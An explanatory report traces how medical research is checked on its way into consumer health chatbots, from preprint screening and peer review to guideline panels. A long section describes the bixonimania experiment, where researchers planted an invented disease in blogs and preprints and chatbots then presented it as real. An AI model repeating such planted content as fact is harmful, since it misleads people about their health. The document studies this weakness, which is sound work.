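# Who checks medical information between publication and a chatbot's answer

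## The steps from a medical study to a chatbot's answer

A consumer health chatbot is an AI assistant that the public uses for health questions. It can be a general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or a product sold only for health questions. Much of what it tells people comes from published medical research, whose findings pass through journals, guidelines, websites and software before they reach the user. Journal editors, expert panels, AI companies, regulators and, more recently, courts each oversee part of this process, but none oversees all of it, and they do not all define checking the same way.

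### The products and the people who use them

Until the end of 2025, people who asked chatbots about health mostly used general ones. Late that year, Verily, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched its Verily Me app (Athni, 2026, *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*). IAPP's *The health AI agent rush* lists five more launches in the first three months of 2026: ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Amazon's Health AI, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Perplexity Health. Google's Health Coach followed in May (Android Authority, 2026, *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice*). On November 15, Apple released a chatbot inside a research study for which it plans to recruit 200,000 Americans (Landi, 2026, *HLTH26*).

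Most of these products can draw on a user's own medical records or data from a watch, but people don't always use them for health questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement that opened the feature to US adults, reports that early testers held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate health area. A check that applied only inside that area would have missed most of their health questions.

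Estimates of how many people do this depend a good deal on how the pollster words the question. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report a survey of more than 5,500 US adults by Gallup and the nonprofit West Health. *The tortoise and the hare of care*, from the digital health investment and advisory group Rock Health, covers 8,000. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) published one poll in March and another, with a different question, in June. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* is the newest survey, with 3,488 respondents.

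| Survey | Date | What counted as use | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | October–December 2025 | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| Rock Health | December 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for a diagnosis, treatment options, drug information or other health information | 32% |
| KFF | Published March 2026 | Used AI in the past year for physical or mental health information | 32% |
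| KFF | Published June 2026 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

Between a quarter and a third of American adults have used chatbots for health information, and the estimates differ partly because the surveys word the question differently. Gallup's write-up gives no time period for its 25%, but an Associated Press story carried by PBS (2026) describes the figure as use in the past 30 days, which would be a much stricter test than Pew's "ever". West Health (2026) equates the same 25% to more than 66 million people. Growth is easier to establish than the level because each pollster compares similar measures over time. Rock Health's share doubled from 16% in one year, and KFF's share of monthly users rose from 17% over two years.

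Some of these people never open a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, 61% of recent users had used a conversational assistant and 55% had used AI built into a web search. According to Consumer Reports' *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, most searches now open with an AI-written answer or summary, so a person can receive one without asking for it.

OpenAI's numbers are far larger because they cover the whole world and include wellness as well as illness. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported over 230 million people a week in January, based on the company's analysis of de-identified conversations, and by July the figure was over 300 million. The 40 million in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) is a daily count, which fits the January weekly figure if most people ask on only one or two days a week. Nobody outside the company can check these counts.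 OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also reports that seven in ten US health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which the company defines as 8am to 5pm. About 63% would do so even if conversations were spread evenly round the clock, because 15 of every 24 hours fall outside that period.

What people do with the answers matters more here than how many people use chatbots. Among the chatbot users Rock Health surveyed, 40% went on to consult a doctor, nurse or other professional, and 18% adjusted their medications. Raynes and Maese found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past month because of what the AI told them. A professional who is consulted has a chance to catch a mistake, but there may be nobody to catch it when users adjust their medications or skip a visit.

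### Six steps

The route from study to answer has six steps: preprint, journal article, guideline or official advice, training data or retrieval, product, and user.

Many studies first appear as preprints, which are complete research papers, including conclusions, that their authors post publicly before peer review. In peer review, other researchers in the field criticise the manuscript. From the day a preprint appears, anyone can read it, and software that gathers text from the web can collect it.

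The authors usually send the same paper to a journal. If the editor and reviewers are satisfied, often after changes, the journal publishes it as an article. Databases then list the article so that doctors and other researchers can find it. The journal can later correct the article or issue a retraction, a formal notice that readers should no longer rely on the article.

One article seldom settles how to treat patients. Medical societies and public agencies convene panels that review the evidence on a question and write a clinical guideline, which is a set of recommendations for care. Health agencies and hospitals then rewrite these recommendations as short, practical advice for the public, such as how much of a medicine to take, how often, and which conditions rule it out. This advice omits most of the uncertainties reported in the original study.

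Next, an AI company may include the text in its training data, the text from which a language model learns, or a search tool may fetch it when somebody asks a question (retrieval). Either way, the article or guideline sits among news stories, advertisements and forum posts, and the people who sort this material may have no medical training.

A company then builds a product around the model, adding instructions, safety rules, and perhaps a search tool and a connection to medical records. The product gives an answer to one person's question rather than a document. In the last step, that person reads the answer and decides what to do.

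Information can reach a chatbot without passing through every step. A chatbot can pick up a preprint that every journal rejected, or a blog post that went through none of the first three steps. A guideline panel's care protects an answer from errors only if the answer draws on the guideline.

### Two ways to produce an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, comparing its predictions with the words that actually follow and adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers to make later predictions more accurate. After training, the model consists of those numbers and has no stored collection of articles to search.

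When someone asks such a model whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure, it generates an answer one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. The answer is usually right if many good documents in the training data agreed, but if the documents were few, outdated or contradictory, it may be wrong and read just as smoothly. Usually nobody can trace a particular sentence back to a particular page. The training data also stop at a cut-off date, so they don't include guideline revisions made after it.

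Besides training a model on text, companies have people judge its answers and use the judgements to adjust how it responds. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians have given feedback on its models' health answers over 600,000 times. Such feedback can teach a model to urge a person with chest pain to get help quickly, but it does not correct the documents the model learned from.

With retrieval, the software turns the question into a search query and runs it on the web or a closed collection of documents. It then gives the model the question and passages from the best matches, and the model writes an answer from those passages, usually with links. OpenAI told Axios that its GPT-5 models are more likely to look up the latest research this way. Apple's study chatbot draws on a narrower set of sources. According to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*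 (2026), Apple says it answers only from trusted medical research, with links to peer-reviewed work, and the company's partner is OpenEvidence, whose AI tool doctors already use.

Different people control what reaches the chatbot by each route. Engineers choose and filter the training data months before anyone asks a question. For retrieval, whoever ranks the search results or maintains the closed collection controls what the chatbot can find, and their decisions take effect immediately. Many products combine the two routes, which can make the links under an answer a little misleading. One sentence may come from the linked page and the next from training, and the two look the same on the screen.

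### Three kinds of check

A typing error on a hospital's web page about acetaminophen (paracetamol) could change the listed adult maximum from the usual 4 grams a day to 8.

A source check screens a document before someone publishes, indexes or uses it, but it doesn't test each statement in the document. The hospital's page passes because the hospital is real and respected, the page has a named author and a recent date, and nothing about it looks suspicious.

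A claim check tests whether the evidence supports a particular medical statement. Here, comparing the 8 grams with the drug's label is enough to show that the page is wrong. The error matters because an overdose of acetaminophen can destroy the liver.

An answer check tests whether a chatbot's answer is correct, whether its sources support it, and whether it is safe for the person asking. Even if the hospital fixes the error, a chatbot might accurately repeat the 4-gram limit to a man who has just mentioned his liver disease and daily drinking. The answer could hurt him even though the source is sound and the statement is true of adults in general.

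Approving websites, checking claims and testing answers take very different amounts of work, which partly explains who does each. One person can approve a whole website in an afternoon, and that approval covers thousands of pages. Checking claims requires a competent person to review every statement. Answers are the hardest to check because people can ask an unlimited number of questions in any circumstances, so a company can only test a sample and hope that it resembles the rest.

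According to BenefitsPRO's *Microsoft joins AI health trend* (2026), Microsoft's clinical team vets the sources behind Copilot Health using principles from the National Academy of Medicine, an American advisory body. This should keep out quacks, but it would not have caught the hospital's typing error. OpenAI checks its models' answers. Physicians write rubrics, which are lists of scored criteria, and the company uses them to grade the models' replies to realistic test questions. The grades measure how a model did on those questions, and no physician reads the replies that individual users get.

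Medical records are another source of error, one that journals and guideline panels can't catch. OpenAI warns that a connected record may still list a medicine the person has stopped taking, and it asks users to check important details against the original source. Even when the literature is right and the model reads it correctly, an outdated record can lead to advice that no longer suits the patient.

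### What obliges anyone to check

The law requires some checks, and an authority or a court can act against whoever leaves them out. For chatbots, the main candidate is the law on medical devices, which can cover software. Whether it covers a given product depends largely on the intended use, the purpose for which the maker offers it. OpenAI's statement in January that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" therefore carries some weight. In Rock Health's survey, which predates that product, 56% of those who had used chatbots for health had looked for a diagnosis based on their symptoms, and nearly three-quarters of the group had used ChatGPT. Courts may have to decide part of the question, since a man in Florida has sued OpenAI over delayed care for a blood clot in his lung, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer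 health* reports.

Other checks rest on a professional norm or a contract. Journals conduct peer review, for example, mainly because scientists would not take them seriously otherwise, and a journal that does it badly risks its reputation more than a fine. A hospital that buys software can require testing in the contract, but someone using a free chatbot cannot negotiate terms. Andrea Downing, a patient advocate whom Rock Health quotes, says that outside the walls of the healthcare system there is "no duty of care".

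The rest is voluntary. This includes Microsoft's vetting of sources, OpenAI's rubrics, and the panel of outside medical experts that Google consulted on its Health Coach. It also includes the pledges on safety and transparency that, Athni notes, several large technology firms have signed with the US agency that runs Medicare. A voluntary check can be more thorough than a compulsory one, but the company chooses the test and the pass mark, and it can drop either without anyone's permission.

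HIPAA, the American health privacy act, comes up in nearly every description of these products and is easy to mistake for a check on their medical advice. It binds hospitals, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. According to Athni, Amazon and Verily market their assistants as HIPAA-compliant, while OpenAI does not market ChatGPT Health that way. The difference matters to anyone worried about who sees their records, but a fully compliant chatbot can still give the wrong dose.

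## What preprint servers and journals check before a study appears

Screeners at a preprint server, the website that hosts preprints, are the first outsiders to look at a manuscript. They check whether it is the kind of document the server takes and whether posting it could hurt anyone. Journal editors and reviewers later examine the findings, but mostly from the manuscript alone, without the patient records behind it.

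### Screening at medRxiv

medRxiv opened in June 2019 and posts preprints on human health. An organisation called openRxiv runs it together with bioRxiv, a sister server for biology. In a note on its procedures, medRxiv (2022) describes two stages of screening.

In the first stage, in-house staff with scientific and editorial expertise check that the submission is complete and that it reports research. They reject opinion pieces, narrative reviews and case reports, which describe one or a few patients. They look for a statement that an independent ethics body approved or exempted the study, and for details that could identify a patient. A clinical trial also needs a registration number, which researchers get by entering their plan in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Software compares the text with material already online to find plagiarism and duplicates.

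Volunteer clinicians and health professionals, whom medRxiv calls Affiliates, carry out the second stage. They mainly check whether the manuscript is health research with methods and data, and whether posting it could harm the public, for example by leading people to ignore important public health measures. Doubtful manuscripts go to an internal team and sometimes to the founders or outside advisers. Screening usually takes two to four days.

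An Affiliate can flag anything odd, but neither stage tests whether the data are real or the statistics correct. A registration number shows only that someone submitted a registration form, and medRxiv tells authors in its FAQ that they can register a trial retrospectively. It also holds authors solely responsible for what they post. Every preprint carries a notice that it has not passed peer review and should not directly inform clinical decisions.

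medRxiv tends to refuse whole categories of material that it can't check. It declines photographs in which a patient's face is recognisable because it can't verify consent, and it accepts only English manuscripts because it can't screen other languages for dangerous content. It can't exclude invented data this way, because every study has data and it would have to refuse them all.

In *medRxiv Preprint Submissions, Posts, and Key Metrics, 2019-2021*, Ross, Sever and colleagues counted 33,342 submissions up to the end of 2021, of which medRxiv posted 83%. The other 17% includes honest reviews and case reports, which the server doesn't take, so it doesn't measure how much bad science was caught. Authors or the server later withdrew 47 of the posted preprints, or 0.17%. That could mean that few were badly wrong or that few people checked them closely. Only 7.9% had received a comment on the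 site. The paper's authors are all cofounders of medRxiv, and their figures predate ChatGPT.

Many preprints never get a second check. Ross and colleagues could match 62% of preprints posted in 2019 to a journal article by the end of their count, when all of them had been online for at least two years. For most of the rest, the few days of screening were probably the only formal check completed.

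### A faster screen at Preprints.org

Preprints.org, which the Swiss publisher MDPI supports, takes papers from every field, including the arts. The current rules are in Preprints.org's *Instructions for Authors*.

| | medRxiv | Preprints.org |
|---|---|---|
| Who screens | In-house staff, then volunteer health professionals | Trained editors, with some help from researchers and an advisory board |
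| Usual time | 2–4 days | 24 hours on working days |
| Case reports | Refused | Accepted |
| Clinical trials | Registration number required | No registration number on the screening list |
| Ethics approval | Statement of independent oversight | Name of the committee, date and project code |
| AI use | Authors describe it in the manuscript | Authors describe it in the manuscript |
| Peer review | None | None |

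Preprints.org asks for more detail on ethics approval than medRxiv does in its screening note. It also requires authors to be "genuine scholars", warns that it may reject submissions with fake names, and bars pseudoscientific statements. But an editor who has a day to check a submission can do little more than confirm that the right items are there. The bigger difference between the servers is that a health professional routinely screens medRxiv's submissions, while Preprints.org's editors call in a specialist when they think they need one.

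No law requires either server to check whether a paper is true. Preprints.org follows the code of the Committee on Publication Ethics, a membership body for publishers and editors, but notes that the code does not yet specifically cover preprints.

### Rules on papers written with AI

By August 2025, medRxiv and bioRxiv were together rejecting more than ten manuscripts a day that looked formulaic and might have come from an AI system. Richard Sever, the head of openRxiv, gave that figure in a Nature report excerpted in *AI Content is Tainting Preprints* (Price, 2025). It amounts to a little over 4% of the roughly 7,000 submissions the two servers received each month. arXiv, the large server for physics, mathematics and computer science, estimated that it rejected about 2% of its submissions as the work of AI or of paper mills, which are businesses that produce scientific papers to order.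 Both percentages leave out any such manuscripts that the screeners missed.

In October 2026 openRxiv explained how it applies its long-standing principles to AI (*How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv*, 2026). Authors must be verifiable humans who belong to an organisation that the server can contact about suspected fraud. They may use AI at any stage, including the writing, as long as they review the result and take responsibility for it. Screeners may investigate further and decline a paper if they find many fabricated references or an entirely AI-generated discussion section. The server can also limit how often one author submits. Automated tools help with screening, but staff make every decision, and authors can appeal.

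These rules mainly test whether a person has read the paper. Someone who carefully fabricates a trial under a real name at a real hospital meets all of them.

arXiv has gone further in punishing carelessness. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a one-year suspension if their paper contains incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output. Citations to papers that don't exist count, and so does a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Later in the year arXiv capped how many papers one person may submit, as Jones (2026), in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, reports. openRxiv says it has yet to see the kind of flood that other archives face, which may explain its milder rules.

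### What journals add

At a journal, an editor reads the manuscript first and can reject it without consulting anyone. If it looks promising, the editor sends it to unpaid reviewers, usually two or three, who comment on the methods, the analysis and whether the conclusions follow from the results. Some medical journals also send trials to a statistician. MDPI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 669,000 submissions to its journals that year and a rejection rate above 60%. A rejected author can submit to another journal, whose editor may never learn of the first editor's objections.

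Publishers have added automated checks to this. MDPI's system, called Ethicality, examines the title, text, references and author details for signs of paper-mill work, fake references and doubtful identities, according to Research Information's *MDPI rolls out AI integrity system to screen manuscripts submissions*. It also looks for AI-written text in the reviewers' reports. MDPI uses separate programs to check for duplicated images and copied text, and leaves the decision to its editors. On December 2, the staff editors of PLOS Medicine explained their publisher's revised rules on using and disclosing AI (*Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

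Reviewers usually don't see the raw data. They get the manuscript, its figures and some summary tables, but not the spreadsheet with a row for each patient, the signed consent forms or the hospital's records. If a table gives the average age of fifty patients as 32.5, a reviewer can check whether that fits the other numbers in the paper, but has to trust that the fifty patients existed.

In a 2021 paper, John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal Anaesthesia, analysed 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He had individual patient data for 153 of them, and judged that 44% of those contained false data, such as blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. For the other 373 he had only the manuscript, and he found false data in 2%. Carlisle made these judgements alone, and part of the gap arose because the journal did not choose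 at random whom to ask for data. Even so, the difference is hard to explain unless most fabrication can't be detected from the manuscript alone.

Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in the manuscript. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major methodological errors into a paper and sent it to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine, and training them made little difference. A journal uses several reviewers, who together should find somewhat more because they won't all miss the same errors.

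Comparing preprints with their later journal versions gives some idea of what peer review changes. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* covers medRxiv preprints on preventing disease, including 161 that journals later published. The size of the reported effect changed in 27 of those (16.8%), usually only slightly. This could mean that the preprints were mostly sound, but it could equally mean that reviewers seldom had the means to find a wrong number. Authors whose preprints never reached a journal most often gave rejection as the reason, so journals probably do more by refusing papers than by correcting the results of those they accept.

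### Paper mills, invented references and public data

Nobody has a reliable count of the paper-mill studies that journals have published. *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* (Lacsina, July 2026) describes a screening tool that found signs of paper-mill work in about 250,000 cancer studies. A flag marks a paper for investigation and doesn't prove fraud. But if even a fifth of the flags were right, about 50,000 fabricated cancer papers would have got past editors and reviewers.

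Invented references are easier to count, because the test is whether the cited article exists. An analysis reported by The Next Web found at least one fake reference in roughly one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate rose about tenfold, from a very low base. A fake reference shows that the authors, reviewers and journal all failed to look it up, which takes a minute, but it doesn't make the paper's results false.

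Invented references may become a less useful sign of AI-written fakes as the models improve. The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik says that such references used to expose these fakes, but that newer ones can look flawless. Her comments appear in 康 (2026), *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, a Chinese-language summary of reporting by the news site MedPage Today. Authors accused of fraud can now also use AI to write long rebuttals, which take editors time to answer.

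A paper can also be misleading when none of its data are fabricated. The US government publishes the results of a large health survey, NHANES, which covers thousands of people's diets, blood tests and illnesses. An author with an AI tool can pick any two columns, test whether they are related and have a manuscript the same day. If authors test a thousand pairs that have no real connection, about fifty will appear related by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and those tend to become papers. Every number in such a paper can be correct, so a reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

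The publisher Frontiers responded by requiring authors who rely only on public datasets to add an experiment or further data from their own institution. In one year it rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts as simple queries of public data, including over 3,000 based on the NHANES survey. The requirement is stricter than checking for AI-written prose and probably more useful, because a chance finding is unlikely to show up again in a second set of data.

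Checking for AI-written prose would no longer help much in screening papers. 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, reports a study of PubMed Central, a large free archive of biomedical papers, by Lena Holzwarth, Dmitry Kobak and others. They counted words that language models overuse and estimated that AI had helped to write 52% of the papers from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. For December 2025 they found traces in 78% of discussion sections and 58% of results sections. Many of these authors were surely using AI to translate or tidy their English. Andrew Gray of University College London points out that detectors can't tell such polishing from wholesale generation, so a journal that rejected every paper with traces of AI would reject most biomedical papers, including many that AI had only polished.

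### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how text from the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers. She and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She described the plan to Rachel Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast. She consulted doctors and patients beforehand to limit the possible harm, and she planted clues that she thought any human reader would notice. One clue was the name, since "mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye doctor would use.

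The word first appeared in March 2024 on Medium, a site where anyone can publish a blog post. Nobody checks medical claims there before posts go up, so the first people who could have stopped the story were the screeners at Preprints.org.

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), arrived on April 15. Its four authors were fictitious. Osmanovic Thunström says a translation program renders the first author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, as "the Lying Loser". The results section calls the program's 92% accuracy impressive "as this entire paper is made up". One item in the reference list is labeled "Fictional Reference". The paper thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and it spells the name of the authors' university two different ways.

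Preprints.org took ten days to approve this paper, compared with its usual 24 hours. The server's record lists the subject as computer science and artificial intelligence, which may have kept the paper away from anyone with medical training. But a computer scientist who read the results would also have noticed something wrong.

The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), claimed to be a randomised trial. The authors submitted it on May 4, a Saturday, and it was online on the Monday. It describes the participants as "made-up" and credits a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in The Simpsons. Apart from the jokes, there are mistakes that a specialist would spot:

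- The "blue" light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which runs from green to red.
- The authors sort skin types by letters such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types.
- The abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but a table puts fifty in each.
- The exposed group began with an average score of 7 out of 10 for pinkness and then rose by 3, so every single participant must have finished at the maximum.

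A peer reviewer might have caught any of these problems, but preprint servers don't do peer review. The server was responsible for checking the paperwork, which was defective. The trial has no registration number, which medRxiv's rules would have required. The authors mention approval by "the Institutional Review Board" but give no name, date or project code, all of which Preprints.org's current instructions require. Nobody submitted the papers to medRxiv, so we can only guess whether its screeners would have enforced their rules, though the second paper at least should have failed there.

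Chatbots repeated the story almost at once. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT discussed whether users' symptoms matched the disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* relays these answers from Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. The first preprint did not go online until April 26, so any earlier answer must have come from the blog posts or the model's own guesswork. Better screening at Preprints.org would not have prevented those earlier answers.

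The companies behind the chatbots could have used their search tools to detect that every page about the disease came from a blog or an unreviewed preprint, and told users this in the chatbot's answer. The preprint's page had the words "not peer-reviewed" near the top.

When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested likelier causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue light. A worried person could have the same conversation, but it takes several steps, and she already knew which diagnosis she was looking for.

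Cureus, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, then published a study by Saumya Banchhor, Sanjeev Gupta and Aneet Mahendra of dark skin around the eyes. It cited a fake bixonimania preprint and treated the disease as an emerging condition. The three authors, a reviewer or an editor could have stopped this by opening the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers increasingly rely on AI and don't read what they cite, although nobody has established how this reference got in. She also thinks that the mention in a reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real, which is plausible, but she did not test it separately.

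Cureus retracted the article on March 30, 2026, only after Nature contacted the journal. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the retraction notice cites "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Nature published Stokel-Walker's report on April 7. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic and colleagues for "fabricated and non-authentic content", nearly two years after posting it. It also withdrew the first paper.

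#### How much the experiment proves

The experiment clearly shows that two absurd papers passed a preprint server's screening and that a journal published an article citing one of them. Its evidence about chatbots is weaker because it had no control condition. The team could have invented a second disease, put nothing about it online and asked the same chatbots about both. Other researchers have put invented medical terms into prompts and found that language models sometimes elaborate on a term simply because the user mentioned it. Copilot may have done this when it called the condition intriguing and rare, since that description contains nothing specific to the fake pages. Gemini's statement about blue light is better evidence that a chatbot drew on those pages, unless the person asking had already mentioned blue light, as some did.

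The word "bixonimania" was also new, so anyone who searched for it in the spring of 2024 found only the team's pages. A fake paper claiming that ibuprofen cures asthma would have to compete with thousands of pages on ibuprofen, and we can't tell from this experiment how it would fare. The results apply best to rare diseases, new drugs and other subjects on which little has been written. Smithsonian magazine and Tangermann also don't report how many questions the team asked in all, so we can't work out an error rate from the answers they quote.

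It is also unclear how the text reached the chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use as training data. But these answers came within weeks of the first blog post, which is probably too soon for training. That suggests retrieval, especially for Copilot, which searched the web. By 2025 or 2026, newer models could also have learned the word in training. That would be harder to fix, because a company can't easily remove a page from a trained model the way it can block one from its search results.

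The clues make the screening failure look worse, and they also made the test easier than catching a real fraud would be. A fraudster would leave out the references to the Enterprise and the Simpsons, give the trial a registration number and name a real hospital. Osmanovic Thunström worries that people with worse motives could copy the method.

#### The replies, and what chatbots answer now

Eight days after the Nature report, the Preprints.org Editorial Office (2026) replied in *Preprints in the Age of AI* that researchers generally understand preprints to be early findings. It called on AI developers to teach their systems to distinguish preprints from reviewed articles. It also listed safeguards it has added since 2024: closer screening of authors, rules on disclosing AI use and a larger role for its advisory board.

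The appeal to AI developers is reasonable up to a point, since a chatbot that mentioned the lack of peer review would have helped. But these papers were fabrications under false names, which the server's current rules forbid, rather than early findings that later research might revise. The new safeguards may well stop a similar paper today, but they evidently did not prompt anyone to recheck the papers already online, which stayed up until Nature wrote about them.

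OpenAI told Nature that its technology had become better at "providing safe, accurate medical information". Nature's own test in March 2026 gave mixed support for that. ChatGPT first answered, correctly, that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". When asked again a few days later, it described the disease as real, so the result of asking only once would have depended on the day.

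After the report appeared, several chatbots began to give the correct answer. By then, a Wikipedia article and extensive press coverage described bixonimania as a hoax, so a search for the word now brings up the correction. Asking a chatbot about bixonimania today therefore reveals little about how it would handle an invented disease that no journalist has written about yet.

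## Who checks clinical guidelines and official health advice

A guideline panel's review is the most thorough check of a medical claim between publication and a chatbot's answer. Journal reviewers judge one manuscript at a time, while a panel gathers and compares the trials on a question, then decides what doctors should do. This takes a year or more and covers only the questions the panel chose. Government officials can also change health advice without this review.

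### From a question to a recommendation

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) describes the process in its first guideline on drugs for obesity in adults, published on December 1, 2025. The guideline covers liraglutide, semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1 and reduce appetite.

WHO staff drafted questions that named the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes to compare. A panel of researchers, doctors, ethicists and people living with obesity discussed the questions in September 2024, then scored each possible outcome from 1 to 9. Outcomes that averaged 7 or more counted as critical, including weight, quality of life, side effects, major heart problems and death.

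Two outside teams then prepared systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers use a method they set in advance to search for all the studies on a question, and they pool the results where they can. One team reviewed the trials of each drug and the treatments patients received alongside it. The other looked at what happens when people stop taking the drugs.

The teams rated the pooled results with GRADE, a widely used system for grading how certain evidence is. It has four levels:

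| Certainty | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers can lower the rating for five reasons, each by one or two levels, according to BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for doctors:

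- **Risk of bias:** the trials had flaws, for example because patients could tell which treatment they were getting.
- **Inconsistency:** the trials disagree with one another.
- **Indirectness:** the trials studied different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** too few people took part to rule out a much smaller or larger effect.
- **Publication bias:** researchers or companies probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

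If ten sound trials agree but together include only 200 patients, one reviewer might lower the rating for imprecision from high to moderate, and another from high to low. BMJ Best Practice accepts that two people can reasonably disagree, but GRADE requires them to explain their ratings so readers can see where they differ.

The panel met online in April and June 2025 to turn the ratings into recommendations. At least 13 of its 18 members had to attend. Before looking at any evidence, the panel agreed to accept a 60% majority if it couldn't reach consensus, but it did reach consensus. Besides benefits and harms, it considered cost, fairness and whether health systems could provide the treatment.

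A panel makes a strong recommendation when it is confident that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and a conditional one when it is less sure or when patients are likely to differ in how they weigh them. This panel made a conditional recommendation, based on moderate-certainty evidence, that the drugs "may be used as long-term treatment for obesity". It also conditionally recommended adding intensive behavioural therapy, based on low-certainty evidence.

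WHO automatically excluded board members and shareholders of companies that make these drugs. It accepted researchers who had worked on trials of the drugs only if they had not led the trial and the money had gone through their institution. Staff searched the web and recent publications for interests that candidates had not declared. WHO also published the candidates' names for public comment. Nobody commented, but WHO's European office found a conflict that ruled out one candidate.

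Outside reviewers read the draft for errors and gaps in the data, but could not change the wording of the recommendations. In a public consultation of just over two weeks, 290 people opened the draft and 16 sent full responses. WHO's handbook also required an internal body, the Guidelines Review Committee, to approve the work before development started and again before publication. The guideline was published more than fourteen months after the panel's first meeting, and planning had started earlier.

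### What the panel did not check

Teams that write systematic reviews usually work from published reports, so they are little more likely than a journal's reviewers to notice that a trial's patients never existed. A trial can also remain in their calculations after a journal retracts it.

WHO itself lists other weaknesses. Drug manufacturers funded most of the trials, and excluding shareholders from the panel doesn't change that. Trials can miss rare or late harms, and the median length of treatment in these was 52 weeks, although WHO says the disease needs lifelong care. Nobody formally reviewed the evidence on cost, so the panel relied on its members' knowledge.

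The guideline also doesn't cover many of the questions people would ask a chatbot. Its recommendation applies to adults with a body mass index of 30 or more, so it leaves out a person with an index of 28 and diabetes, although some of the trials included people below 30. Someone who asks what happens after stopping the drug will find only that data are limited, because the panel left that question for an update. A chatbot will probably answer both people anyway. If it links to WHO under its answer, readers may think the panel checked advice it never considered.

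The short summary "WHO recommends these drugs" is roughly true, but it leaves out most of the panel's doubts and the fact that the recommendation is conditional.

### Who checks the guideline makers

In 2007 Andrew Oxman and colleagues reported in The Lancet that WHO's recommendations relied heavily on expert opinion and rarely on systematic reviews. WHO set up the Guidelines Review Committee the same year. According to WHO, the committee, whose members include WHO staff and can include outsiders, sets the methods for guidelines and makes sure that departments follow them. *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines*, by Porgo, Ferri and Norris, covers first submissions from 2014 to 2017, including documents that the committee had rejected or approved only on conditions.

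WHO's Guidelines Review Committee doesn't review everything that carries WHO's name. Under WHO's internal rules, temporary recommendations that its director-general issues in a health emergency don't count as guidelines. Practical manuals should draw on an approved guideline and refer to it directly. A user who sees "according to WHO" in a chatbot's answer can't tell which kind of document the chatbot found.

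In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes draft guidelines for comment and replies to the organisations that respond. NICE plans to halve the staff time spent on each piece of guidance by 2030, partly by using AI in its evidence reviews. That could get new evidence to doctors sooner, but checking takes up much of the time NICE hopes to save.

Outsiders can assess a guideline with AGREE II, a questionnaire of 23 items that each assessor scores from 1 to 7. The items include how the guideline's panel searched for evidence, whether patients took part and whether a funder influenced the content. A panel can score well on all of them and still recommend the wrong treatment. AGREE II is a source check in the terms used above, because the assessor judges how the panel worked without repeating the work.

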